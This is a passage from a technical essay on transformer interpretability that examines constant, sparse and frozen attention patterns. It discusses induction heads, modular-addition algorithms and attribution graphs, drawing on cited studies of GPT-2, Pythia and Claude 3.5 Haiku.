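A fully linear model would also be a poor language model. Replacing one token would change the logits by a fixed amount whatever the other tokens were, so "not" could never reverse the effect of "good". Real models have MLPs, which can make one token's effect depend on another. Elhage and colleagues also left out MLPs, but acknowledge that they contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and that many attention heads interact with them.

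The path expansion therefore has to stop at the first MLP's nonlinear function, but it does reach the weighted sum that each neuron computes before applying that function. If the heads before the MLP are constant, that sum is a linear function of the text.

### Reading GPT-2's first layer from its weights

Gibson used this fact to find out what neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small respond to. The method combines the six heads, out of the layer's 12, whose positional kernels decay slowly. Gibson calls this combination the contextual circuit, and it amounts to a weighted average over roughly the last 50 tokens, with recent tokens counting most.

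The six heads do not have constant patterns in the strict sense, because a token's weight depends partly on what the token is. But their softmax denominators barely change between similar texts, so Gibson treats them as constants, and each token's whole contribution can then go in a table. The combined effect of the six heads on the input to neuron $m$ is approximately

$$z_m \approx \sum_{i} \pi_i\, u_m(t_i), \qquad u_m(t) = \sum_h \frac{c_h(t)}{D_h}\; o_h(t) \cdot w_m.$$

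Here $\pi_i$ is a single positional kernel, the median of the six, and $c_h(t)$ is head $h$'s content factor for token $t$. $D_h$ is the head's denominator, $o_h(t)$ is the vector its OV circuit produces from the token, and $w_m$ contains neuron $m$'s input weights. Gibson also treats the normalisation before the MLP as a constant scale, omitted here. Each token in the vocabulary gets one number per neuron, $u_m(t)$, and the neuron receives a weighted average of those numbers.

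Everything except the denominators $D_h$ comes from the weights, and Gibson computed those on one ordinary piece of prose, the calibration text. This works better for heads that attend broadly. If a head's content factors have a standard deviation of half their mean, and the tokens are independent, the denominator varies by about 5% for a kernel with an effective token count of 100. For a local kernel with a count of 3, it varies by 29%, so the method would fail for the heads that look most positional.

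To find neurons that respond to context, Gibson kept those whose twentieth-largest token contribution exceeded 5. The tokens with the largest contributions usually pointed to a recognisable topic or style, such as astronomy, medical research, crime reporting or program code. For neuron 704, the highest contributions came from tokens such as "favour", "Labour" and "BBC", and the lowest from "color", "defense" and "Texas". The neuron seems to detect Commonwealth as opposed to American English. It was inactive on the calibration text, so recording activity there would not have revealed it.

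The neurons on the published list are probably easier to interpret than the full set. Gibson had a language model label the neurons and told it to leave out those dominated by malformed tokens and any it classed as offensive, so we can't use the list to estimate what share of the selected neurons have a clear meaning.

Gibson then compared the formula with the model's real behaviour on 1,000 web texts, putting "the" at the current position each time. For the median neuron, the correlation between predicted and actual contributions was 0.95, and the prediction left 14% of the variance unexplained. With a correlation of 0.95, even the best rescaling of the predictions would leave about 10% unexplained. The other four points or so are errors of scale or offset, the kind a wrong denominator produces. This comparison is rough because both figures are medians.

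The same problem is clearer with the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of stop words. For religious text, the formula consistently underestimated how strongly the six heads drove a neuron. For program code, Gibson suggests using a piece of code as the calibration text. A result read from these weights therefore holds for texts similar to the calibration text, a narrower range than in the fourth premise but much wider than a single prompt.

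The validation leaves out the current token and the other six heads, which also affect a neuron's activity. The formula describes only the first layer and relies on GPT-2's added position vectors. With RoPE, a head's preference between two tokens can depend on their positions, so in principle one head could attend to copies of the current token at even positions and act as an induction head at odd ones. Gibson made a preliminary check of Pythia models and could not rule out behaviour of this kind.

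Elhage and colleagues read behaviour from the weights of one-layer models whose attention depends on content, so constant attention isn't necessary for this. They even predicted mistakes. One head that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also had to raise "keep … in bay", because its QK and OV circuits can't represent the three words jointly. But the weights of such a head give only its attention scores. How much attention a token finally gets depends on every other token in the text, and a stable softmax denominator removes that dependence.

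### Markov chains and position-only layers

Constant attention has been most useful to theorists studying small models trained on Markov chains. In a Markov chain of order $k$, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last $k$ symbols. Each training sequence comes from a different, randomly chosen chain, so the model can't memorise the probabilities and has to find earlier places in the sequence where the last $k$ symbols occurred and count what came next. A head that attends to exactly those places is called an induction head of order $k$.

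In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) assume that attention depends only on position in every layer but the last. They trained a two-layer attention-only model on first-order Markov chains and averaged its first-layer attention over 100 sequences. Almost every position attended to the symbol just before it, with little variation between sequences.

Under this assumption, they prove that an attention-only model with $L$ layers and $H_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$ cannot form an induction head of order $k$ in its last layer if

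$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (H_\ell + 1) \le k - 2.$$

The left-hand side is the number of paths through the position-only layers. The more symbols the last head has to compare, the more paths the model needs, and spreading attention over several positions doesn't avoid this limit. With one head per layer, a two-layer model fails at order 4 and above, and a three-layer model fails at order 6 and above.

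This is the strongest use of the path expansion, because it leads to a general result about what a model can compute. But standard transformers, which have MLPs and layer normalisation, exceed the limit. With one head per layer, Rajaraman and colleagues' two-layer models learned chains of order 4, and their three-layer models learned chains of order 8, the highest order tested. The assumption of fixed attention is also weakest at higher orders, where the theorem matters. The clearest evidence for it comes from chains of order 1, and the researchers found that attention varied more with the input at higher orders.

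*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows how the extra parts help by constructing a two-layer model with one head per layer that works for any order. The first head always applies the same weights to the previous $k$ symbols, and these weights triple with each step back. For $k = 3$, they are 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. Every sequence of three symbols then produces a different mixture, much as every string of digits gives a different number. With symbols a and b, the sequence a, b, a produces the mixture (0.77, 0.23), and a, a, a produces (1, 0).

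The second head has to find the earlier mixture that matches the current one, and a plain dot product can pick out the wrong one. The dot product of (0.77, 0.23) with itself is 0.65, but with (1, 0) it is 0.77, so the head would attend more to the wrong sequence. Layer normalisation fixes this by scaling the mixtures to the same length. The match then scores 1 and the other sequence 0.96, and with large queries and keys, that small difference can be enough to give the match nearly all of the attention.

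The MLP between the two heads is just as important. The second head needs two mixtures, one of the $k$ symbols before each position and one of the latest $k$ symbols, including the current one. The first head supplies only the first mixture. The MLP picks out the oldest symbol in it, which always has more than two-thirds of the weight. The model can then remove that symbol, add the current one and adjust the weights to form the second mixture.

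In models trained on chains of order 3, first-layer attention similarly rose over the previous three symbols and was zero beyond them. The paper's proof that training finds such a solution covers only chains of order 1, in a simplified model where training adjusts just the position scores and one scaling factor.

A formula completely describes the constant attention pattern of this model's first head, but explaining what the pattern is for requires the nonlinear parts, normalisation and the MLP. An analyst who treated those parts as minor complications would conclude that the model could not do the task.

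### Constant patterns and sparse patterns

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that much of the difficulty of interpreting transformers comes from how many positions exchange information. They trained a small transformer with four layers and one attention head per layer to add two-digit numbers. It added correctly, but it spread information about each digit over all the positions, and its attention patterns gave little idea of how it worked.

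They then trained a second model with a penalty on each connection between positions. In its first layer, each digit of the answer attended to the two digits to be added. In its second layer, a position attended to the carry only when there was one. This model is much easier to understand, even though its routing depends on the input.

For models that have already been trained, the researchers add a gate to every attention weight. The gate for positions $i$ and $j$ is a random choice between 1 (open) and 0 (closed), with

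$$P(g_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-q_i \cdot k_j)},$$

and the head's output becomes $\sum_j g_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a chosen limit. Whenever the loss is under the limit, the penalty on open gates gets relatively stronger, and when the loss goes over, it gets weaker.

| Model | Text length | Loss before | Loss after | Connections left |
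|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 512 | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

In GPT-2, Draye and colleagues' method leaves fewer than ten connections per head on a 64-token text, so in a typical head most positions attend to nothing, which an ordinary softmax doesn't allow. They describe the method as preserving performance, but perplexity rose by about 2% in GPT-2 and 5% in OLMo.

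To measure circuit size, the researchers gave each model a prompt and an altered version with a different answer. They ranked the heads by how much the model's preference for the right answer changed when they replaced a head's activity with its activity on the altered prompt. Then they counted how many of the top heads were needed to account for 90% of that preference. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads, compared with 9 for the sparse version. On the other tasks, which included choosing the right name and completing a function's documentation, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

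The head counts are more informative than the connection counts, because the sparse models have hundreds of times fewer connections overall, so their smaller circuits are partly a consequence of the method. The circuits also belong to the retrained models. GPT-2 went through 1.2 million further training steps, and its new circuits may not be simplified versions of the old ones.

Draye and colleagues also studied how features affect one another in GPT-2. A feature is a direction in a model's activity that tends to correspond to a recognisable property of the text. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they traced how features for "large" raise the probability of "small". Five heads carried 80% of the effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Across ten such analyses, 90% of the influence of one feature on another passed through 3.4 times fewer heads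 on average in the sparse model than in the original.

All of these gains came from sparsity, since queries and keys still control both the gates and the attention weights. Constancy and sparsity are separate virtues, and a head can have either one without the other:

| | Reads from few positions | Reads from many positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Same pattern on every input** | A previous-token head | A head that averages evenly over the whole text |
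| **Pattern changes with the input** | An induction head that has found a match | A head that averages over the stop words |

A constant attention pattern lets an analyst reuse one description on many texts, and a sparse one keeps the description of any one text short. The patterns in Dong and colleagues' model with constant random attention are constant but not sparse. Every position receives a little of every earlier one, so knowing the patterns in advance would hardly help anyone follow a carry when the model adds two numbers. Gibson's neurons show that a broad pattern isn't always hard to interpret, but they depend only on a weighted average of the recent text, and the order of the tokens barely affects them.

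When Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their average importance over many prompts, instead of prompt by prompt, the sparse model's circuits were still smaller than the original's on every task except one. On Greater-Than, where GPT-2 has to complete a year with a later one, the sparse model needed more heads. The researchers suggest that the sparse model uses different circuits for different versions of the task. If so, making attention sparse simplified the explanation for each prompt but left fewer explanations that carry over from one prompt to the next.

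## Where content-dependent computation happens when routing is fixed

A constant attention pattern shows where a head moves information, but not what the model does with it. Other parts of the model must respond to the differences between texts, so the model may be just as hard to explain, with the difficulty shifted to those parts.

For a single head, the first step of the argument is exact. Write $o_j = v_j W_O$ for the vector a head copies from position $j$, and $\bar o_j$ for the average of that vector over many texts. If the attention weights are constant, the head's output at position $i$ differs from its own average by

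$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(o_j - \bar o_j),$$

so all the variation comes from the values. That variation has two sources. If $\mu_t$ is the average of $o_j$ over all occurrences of token $t$, then

$$o_j - \bar o_j = (\mu_{t_j} - \bar o_j) + (o_j - \mu_{t_j}).$$

The first term depends on which token is at position $j$, and the second on what earlier layers have added to that token's vector in this text. In the first layer of a RoPE model, the second term is zero because there are no earlier layers.

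A weighted sum of these values is linear, so one token's effect can depend on another token only through a nonlinear part of the model, usually an MLP or the attention scores of a later head.

### Matching in a later head

The induction circuit continues repeated text by combining a fixed head with a content-dependent head, which must be in different layers. For example, given a start marker followed by "red fox saw red", the model should predict "fox".

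The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it copies the token just before into a separate set of coordinates in the residual stream, so the vector at "fox" now also records that "red" came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, builds its keys from these records and its query from the current token. Suppose a match gives a score of 6 and everything else gives 0:

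| Position | Token | Copied by the previous-token head | Score for the query "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | start marker | 0 |
| 2 | red | start marker | 0 |
| 3 | fox | red | 6 |
| 4 | saw | fox | 0 |
| 5 | red | saw | 0 |

The last token puts 99% of its attention on "fox". The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it reads from, which raises the logit of "fox".

If the text is "saw red fox red" instead, the previous-token head's attention pattern stays the same but its values change. The record of "red" is now at position 4, so the induction head's attention moves there. Without the previous-token head, the key at "fox" would contain no information about "red" and the match would fail.

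An analyst can replace the first head's pattern with a constant and lose nothing. But the head matters because a later head compares the first head's output with the current token, and the pattern alone doesn't show this. Similarly, the models in which Li and colleagues fixed a quarter of the heads could still do associative recall because the other heads kept the queries and keys needed for matching.

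### Selection in an MLP

If no later head can match content, an MLP has to choose among values that fixed heads have already gathered. The drawback shows up in a small task where the input is four digits followed by a pointer from 1 to 4, and the answer is the digit at the pointer's position. For the digits 7, 2, 9, 4 and the pointer 3, the answer is 9.

One attention head can retrieve the digit at the position a pointer specifies, without an MLP, if its attention can depend on the pointer. The query for "3" matches the key of the third position, and the OV circuit copies the digit there.

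With constant patterns, the model needs four heads, each of which always copies one slot to the last position. Suppose each slot gets ten coordinates there, one per digit, so that $x_{s,v}$ is 1 if slot $s$ contains digit $v$ and 0 otherwise. Four more coordinates hold the pointer, with $p_s = 1$ for the slot it names. The MLP can then use one unit for each combination of slot and digit:

$$h_{s,v} = \max(0,\; p_s + x_{s,v} - 1).$$

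A unit is 1 only if the pointer selects its slot and the slot contains its digit. Adding up the units for each digit gives the answer. This takes 40 units, and exactly one is active on any input.

A more compact code needs fewer units. If each digit is a single number $x_s$ from 0 to 9, the four units $\max(0,\, x_s + 9p_s - 9)$ are enough, because each one outputs its slot's digit when the pointer selects that slot and zero otherwise. With either code, the number of units grows with the number of slots multiplied by the number of coordinates per value. Choosing among 100 slots that each hold 64 numbers would take 6,400 units by this method, but GPT-2 Small has only 3,072 in each MLP. The last position would also have to hold all 6,400 numbers at once in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The single head with a variable pattern copies only the 64 numbers it needs. Value lookup, the task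 at which the constant-attention model MixiT failed, is even harder because it also requires finding the matching key.

Fixed routing also makes it harder to see which slot the model used on a given input. The single head's attention pattern shows this, but the four fixed heads have the same patterns on every input, so an analyst has to look for it in the MLP's units, which are rarely as tidy in a trained model as they are here.

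### A different way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared constant with ordinary attention on modular addition and examined what the MLP does. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others always gave both numbers equal weight.

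Both kinds of model usually learned to represent each number as a point on several circles. On one circle, the number $a$ has the coordinates $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles, but the formula for this contains products:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb.$$

Ordinary attention can multiply, because its weights depend on the input and they multiply the values. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock. Constant attention can only average the two points, which gives

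$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint lies on a line at half the required angle, so the MLP has to double that angle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint is at 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The MLP can double the angle using absolute values, since $|\cos\theta| - |\sin\theta|$ is roughly $\cos 2\theta$. This method is called the Pizza because the answer depends on which slice of the disc contains the midpoint.

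The Pizza has a characteristic weakness. Opposite points such as 10 and 4 have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, where every direction is equally good. The score for a candidate answer $c$ therefore shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention model's embeddings, this formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The model made up for the weakness by using several circles with different spacings. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six.

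Zhong and colleagues also trained models whose attention blended the computed pattern with the constant one. As the share of computed attention rose, the models switched from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Wider models switched at a higher share, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to their more capable linear layers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this contrast in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the inputs to the MLP's nonlinear function, including those in the two models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both models, the units for a given circle formed the same disc of midpoints, and two dimensions captured over 99% of their variance. They also trained 703 networks of each design and found that units in both designs usually responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, as the Pizza algorithm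 predicts. On this account, ordinary attention adds only a weak nonlinearity, and most of the computation in both designs happens in the MLP.

The two designs still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly a model's output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. Their constant-attention example scored 99% and their ordinary one 33%. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the designs very close under this measure too, but their statistics show a large difference. The logits don't settle whether the designs differ, either. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the full logits of a constant-attention model fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. Each unit in that model also responded weakly at twice its main frequency, which strengthened the answer for nearly opposite numbers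 and so hid the Pizza formula's weakness there.

If Zhong and colleagues are right, fixing the attention made the model learn a different algorithm, one that does the nonlinear step in the MLP. Fixing it changed little if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that the ordinary model already did most of this step in its MLP. Either way, the constant model's attention pattern, one half and one half, is trivial to describe and doesn't explain how the model adds.

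### What the values carry

The values a head moves can also depend on context. Before a later head reads from the word "bank", earlier layers may have added information about whether the text is about rivers or money. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella measure how much of a head's behaviour comes from changes in these values and how much from unusual attention.

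They begin with the table of average token preferences described earlier, which predicts a weight $\hat a_t$ for each token $t$ in a text without regard to word order. Multiplying these weights by the average values $\mu_t$ predicts the head's output. This prediction is the head's mean field. If the head actually gives token $t$ the weight $a_t$ and copies $o_t$ from it, the error in the prediction is

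$$\sum_t a_t o_t - \sum_t \hat a_t \mu_t = \underbrace{\sum_t (a_t - \hat a_t)\, o_t}_{\text{unusual attention}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \hat a_t\,(o_t - \mu_t)}_{\text{contextualised values}}.$$

Suppose the table predicts a weight of 0.6 for "bank", but the true weight is 0.8. In one coordinate, the value of "bank" is normally 1 but is 3 in this text, and all the other values are zero. The head writes $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$, where the mean field predicts $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. Unusual attention contributes $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ of the 1.8 difference, and the contextualised value contributes $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. The part that needs both changes, $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, counts as attention here but would count as values if we subtracted in the other order.

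The researchers define a head's deviation as one minus the cosine between its real and predicted outputs. They divide it among the terms according to how far each one turns the output away from the prediction. The table gives the averages over all heads.

| Prompts | GPT-2: attention | GPT-2: values | Gemma-2-2B: attention | Gemma-2-2B: values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens that begin to repeat | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
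| Five worked examples of a task, then a question | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Web text | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Random tokens without repetition | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Unusual attention is the larger part of the deviation in every row. On web text, the values account for about 38% of the deviation in both models. But the attention term is also large for random texts, because they combine tokens that rarely occur together and the average preferences predict their attention poorly. The values term separates meaningful prompts from random ones much better. It differs by about seven standard deviations between prompts with worked examples and random ones in both models, while the attention term differs by less than one, with opposite signs in the two models. So when a model infers a task from examples, much of the evidence for it is in the content its heads move.

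These figures don't measure how much computation is left to the values when routing is fixed. The method ignores word order, so it counts even a previous-token head's constant pattern as unusual. If the baseline were the head's mean pattern, the attention term would be zero and the whole deviation would be attributed to the values.

### Fixed heads that supply other heads

Before ranking the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, Adler, Byers and Crovella averaged each head's real and predicted outputs for each current token over all the texts containing that token. This removes much of the effect of word order. Three induction heads ranked in the top 20, and three of the previous-token heads that feed them ranked in the bottom 15. The researchers suggest that looking something up in a text generally takes two stages. First, an early head applies the same rule everywhere, before the model has computed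 which records it will need. Then a later head reads the records selectively.

The induction circuit fits that description, but not all the heads at the bottom of the ranking are constant. The paper describes these previous-token heads as always attending one position back, yet on repeated random tokens they put only 18% to 33% of their attention there.

The later heads in such a circuit can depend on the values as much as on where they attend. The top 20 also includes five name movers, which help the model complete the earlier sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". On web text, the values term was larger than the attention term for all five, and about twice as large for two. For the three induction heads, the attention term was larger.

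A head can also rank high without processing content. Five of the top seven heads, four in the second layer and one in the third, write information about position. For each head, the current token's position explains at least 90% of the variation in its output between occurrences of the same token. One of these heads usually reads from the previous token and copies that token's absolute position, which GPT-2's position vectors make available in the values.

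Three of the other heads read almost entirely from the start marker, whose value is the same wherever they read it from, so the information in their output comes from the attention weight. The weight on the marker changes smoothly along the text, and the current token's position vector explains between 91% and 99.6% of its variation. The attention pattern therefore varies little from text to text, but the output still gives later layers information about how far into the text the current token is.

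Later heads use the positional part of the five heads' outputs. Removing it raised the loss by 0.0117, compared with 0.0003 when the researchers removed the same directions from other second-layer heads. The first removal mainly changed the attention patterns of third-layer heads, and the loss rose most for tokens inside numbers. An analyst who dismissed the five heads as fixed would miss their effect on where third-layer heads attend.

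### Before routing depends on content

Early in training, attention contributes almost nothing beyond its average behaviour. Adler, Byers and Crovella tested 19 checkpoints of each of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They replaced every head's output with its mean field wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most common, which covers about 65% of positions. Up to about step 100, the replacement left the loss almost exactly unchanged, although training had already reduced the loss by more than 3.

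The table of token preferences barely changed over those steps, so the models were learning through their embeddings, value matrices and MLPs. The heads still spread their attention almost evenly, so their patterns were nearly constant too.

The result supports the relocation argument less than it seems to. The mean field uses average values, so contextualised values weren't contributing anything noticeable either. Much of what a language model learns first is how common each token is and which token tends to follow which, and neither requires moving information between positions. The early models didn't need content-dependent routing mainly because they did little content-dependent computation of any kind.

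After step 128 the replacement began to raise the loss, and the increase grew sharply as induction heads formed. Between 10 and 100 billion training tokens, two of the Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B had losses of about 4.9 to 5.5 with the replacement and between 2.4 and 2.9 without it. By then the models relied heavily on unusual attention, contextualised values or both, but this experiment replaces the two together, so it can't separate their effects.

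### Known routes, unknown arithmetic

Even a detailed map of a model's routes can leave its main computation unexplained. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to take a number $N$ below 1,000, a base $B$ and a position $D$, and find the digit at position $D$ when $N$ is written in base $B$. In base 16, for example, 300 is $1 \cdot 256 + 2 \cdot 16 + 12$, so the answer is 12 for position 0 and 2 for position 1. The models got 99.8% of answers right on combinations of numbers and bases held out from training.

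The formula for the answer is $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$, which suggests that a model might compute $B^D$, then divide, round down and take the remainder. Linear probes, which are regressions on a model's internal vectors, seemed to support this. At the token that gives $D$, they predicted $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions read from that token by replacing the keys and values they read there with those from another prompt. When the other prompt had a different $N$ or $B$, the answer never changed. When it had a different $D$, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.8% of the time. The answer positions therefore received only the digit position through this route, although the vector also contained the quotient.

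A search for the attention routes that the models needed kept 28% of the possible links between positions, and accuracy was still 93.4%. In the resulting circuits, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the answer positions by mostly separate routes and met only there. Darade and Thorat did not fully decompose the computation that follows, so how the models compute the division and the remainder, or what they do instead, remains unexplained.

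These models used ordinary learned attention, and training shuffled the order of the three inputs, so the heads had to use the labels marking each one. The study therefore doesn't test constant routing, but it does show that we can know which information reaches a position without knowing how the model combines it.

### Does it help that the places are known?

A defender of fixed routing can still argue that the remaining work is confined to known places. If every head's attention pattern is constant, the analyst knows which positions feed each MLP on every text, and which earlier tokens cannot affect a given output. In a 12-layer model whose heads read only from the current and previous tokens, the output at a position can depend only on the last 13 tokens. If the heads read from windows of 50 tokens, including the current one, the limit is 589. These limits are approximate in practice because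 softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

Constant attention has also helped researchers to explain an MLP. Yip and colleagues studied a model that adds modulo 59 with constant attention and 512 MLP units. Each unit mainly serves one circle and responds to the midpoint's direction at its own angle $\phi_i$. In its output weights, the angle is almost exactly $2\phi_i$. Summing over many units with evenly spread angles approximates an integral:

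$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\left(0,\; \cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right) \cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3} \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each unit acts like one rectangle in a numerical estimate of the area under a curve, and together the units double the angle. A single formula therefore approximates hundreds of units, with an error of only 3% to 5% on real inputs.

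The explanation gives only a loose guarantee of accuracy. When Yip and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the error from the weights, without trying every input, the limit was between 48% and 70%, depending on the circle. The structure also varied between models. Of the 151 models they trained, 100 had matching main frequencies in the inputs and outputs of every unit, and in 78 of those 100, the angles approximately doubled on every circle.

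Besides constant attention, this success depended on the model having only one layer, the researchers knowing the function it computed, and earlier work having already found the circles. Analysts of language models usually don't know in advance what function an MLP computes. MLPs also hold most of a transformer's parameters, so confining content-dependent computation to them doesn't narrow the search much.

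The reply also holds only if every earlier head is constant, and trained language models mix constant heads with content-dependent ones. Suppose an induction head finds a name 800 tokens back and writes it at the current position, and a previous-token head in the next layer copies it one position forward. The second head's pattern is the same on every text, so an analyst knows exactly which position it reads from. But the name could have come from anywhere in the text, and to find out where, the analyst still has to explain the induction head's queries and keys.

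## What is lost when an analyst freezes attention on one prompt

Queries and keys are hard to explain, so analysts often leave them out by freezing the attention patterns recorded on one prompt. Frozen attention is therefore a choice of method, not a property of the model.

### How attribution graphs use frozen attention

The best-known method of this kind is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It shows how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's MLPs with only about a hundred features active at each position. Error nodes make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.

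The researchers wanted each feature's effect on later features to be linear, so that the effects add up. The transcoder takes the place of the MLPs' nonlinear functions, and the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation stay at the values recorded on the prompt. Everything between two features is then linear, for the same reason that a constant head is. If feature $s$ has activation $\alpha_s$, its edge to a later feature $t$ is

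$$A_{s \to t} = \alpha_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. The total input to feature $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges.

With the error nodes included, the frozen version reproduces every activation of the original model on that prompt. The two come apart once something changes. If the residual stream changes slightly, the change in a head's output has two parts:

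$$\delta\,\text{out}_i \approx \underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\, \delta v_j\, W_O}_{\text{changed values}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \delta a_{ij}\, v_j W_O}_{\text{changed attention}}.$$

An attribution graph that freezes attention on one prompt shows what information each head moves between positions, but not how the input determines where the head attends. Nothing is lost if the head's attention pattern is constant, but if the head selects its sources by content, the graph may omit most of what matters about it.

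Even a graph that works well can have gaps of this kind. In one of the paper's examples, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence in it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, an effect the graph can't show.

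Freezing attention is still routine. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used it before attribution graphs existed, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) use it in their attribution graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator and leaves the causes of attention patterns to future work, as "a separate, harder problem".

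### A question whose answer is missing from the graph

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission makes the graph "essentially useless". In one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers "B". The graph traces the answer to the letter "B" in the list and to a feature active on the tokens after it. That is correct, but it would be equally correct for a model that always picked the second option. The graph leaves out how the model determined that 1945 was right. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues write in *Progress on Attention* that, for such questions, "all of the interesting logic" is in the choice of which answer to attend to.

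Suppose a single head makes this choice, and its OV circuit copies the letter of the option it reads from. If its scores for the three options are 0, 5 and 0, its attention weights are 0.007, 0.987 and 0.007, and the model answers "B". If we instead ask when the American Civil War ended, the scores become 0, 0 and 5, and the model answers "C". But if we freeze the weights from the first prompt, the model still answers "B", because the question doesn't affect the letters. In this simplified case, the graph has no edge from the question to the answer, even though the question determines the answer.

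*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found a similar arrangement in Chinchilla, DeepMind's large language model. Some heads read from the end of the correct option's text and write to the final position. This changes the queries of other heads at that position, which then attend to the correct letter. An analysis with frozen attention would miss any influence that passes through those queries.

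### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of two residual stream vectors, so splitting each vector into parts also splits the score. Let $c^{(i)}_m$ be the parts of the vector at position $i$, one for each active feature, plus a bias and an error term. Then

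$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_m \sum_n c^{(i)}_m\, W_{QK}\, c^{(j)\top}_n.$$

Each term is a QK attribution, the amount by which one query-side part and one key-side part together raise or lower the score. A hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by the size of their attributions.

The formula predates its use in attribution graphs. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied it to a model trained on the board game Othello. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) proposed tracing information through the OV circuits first, then explaining only the attention scores that turned out to be important.

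To find out which scores those are, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. For a source feature at position $j$ and a target feature at position $i$ one layer later, with directions $u_s$ and $u_t$, head $h$ contributes

$$\alpha_s\, \alpha_t\; a^{h}_{ij}\; u_s W^{h}_{OV}\, u_t^{\top}.$$

This works only between adjacent layers, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features. The researchers therefore use a separate set of features for the residual stream at every layer, but they lose exact linearity through the MLPs, so an explanation may be more specific to its prompt.

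For the question about World War II, the researchers found that a fairly small group of heads carried the answer. These heads' attention scores depended on "correct answer" features on the key side, which were active on the tokens of option B. The query-side bias also contributed to the scores, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. A feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency. In the simplified example, the bias might supply 2 points of B's score of 5 and the multiple-choice feature the other 3. The researchers checked this account by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option, which changed the model's answer.

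We know how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not in detail how it comes to mark 1945. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of World War II, but error nodes obscure the rest.

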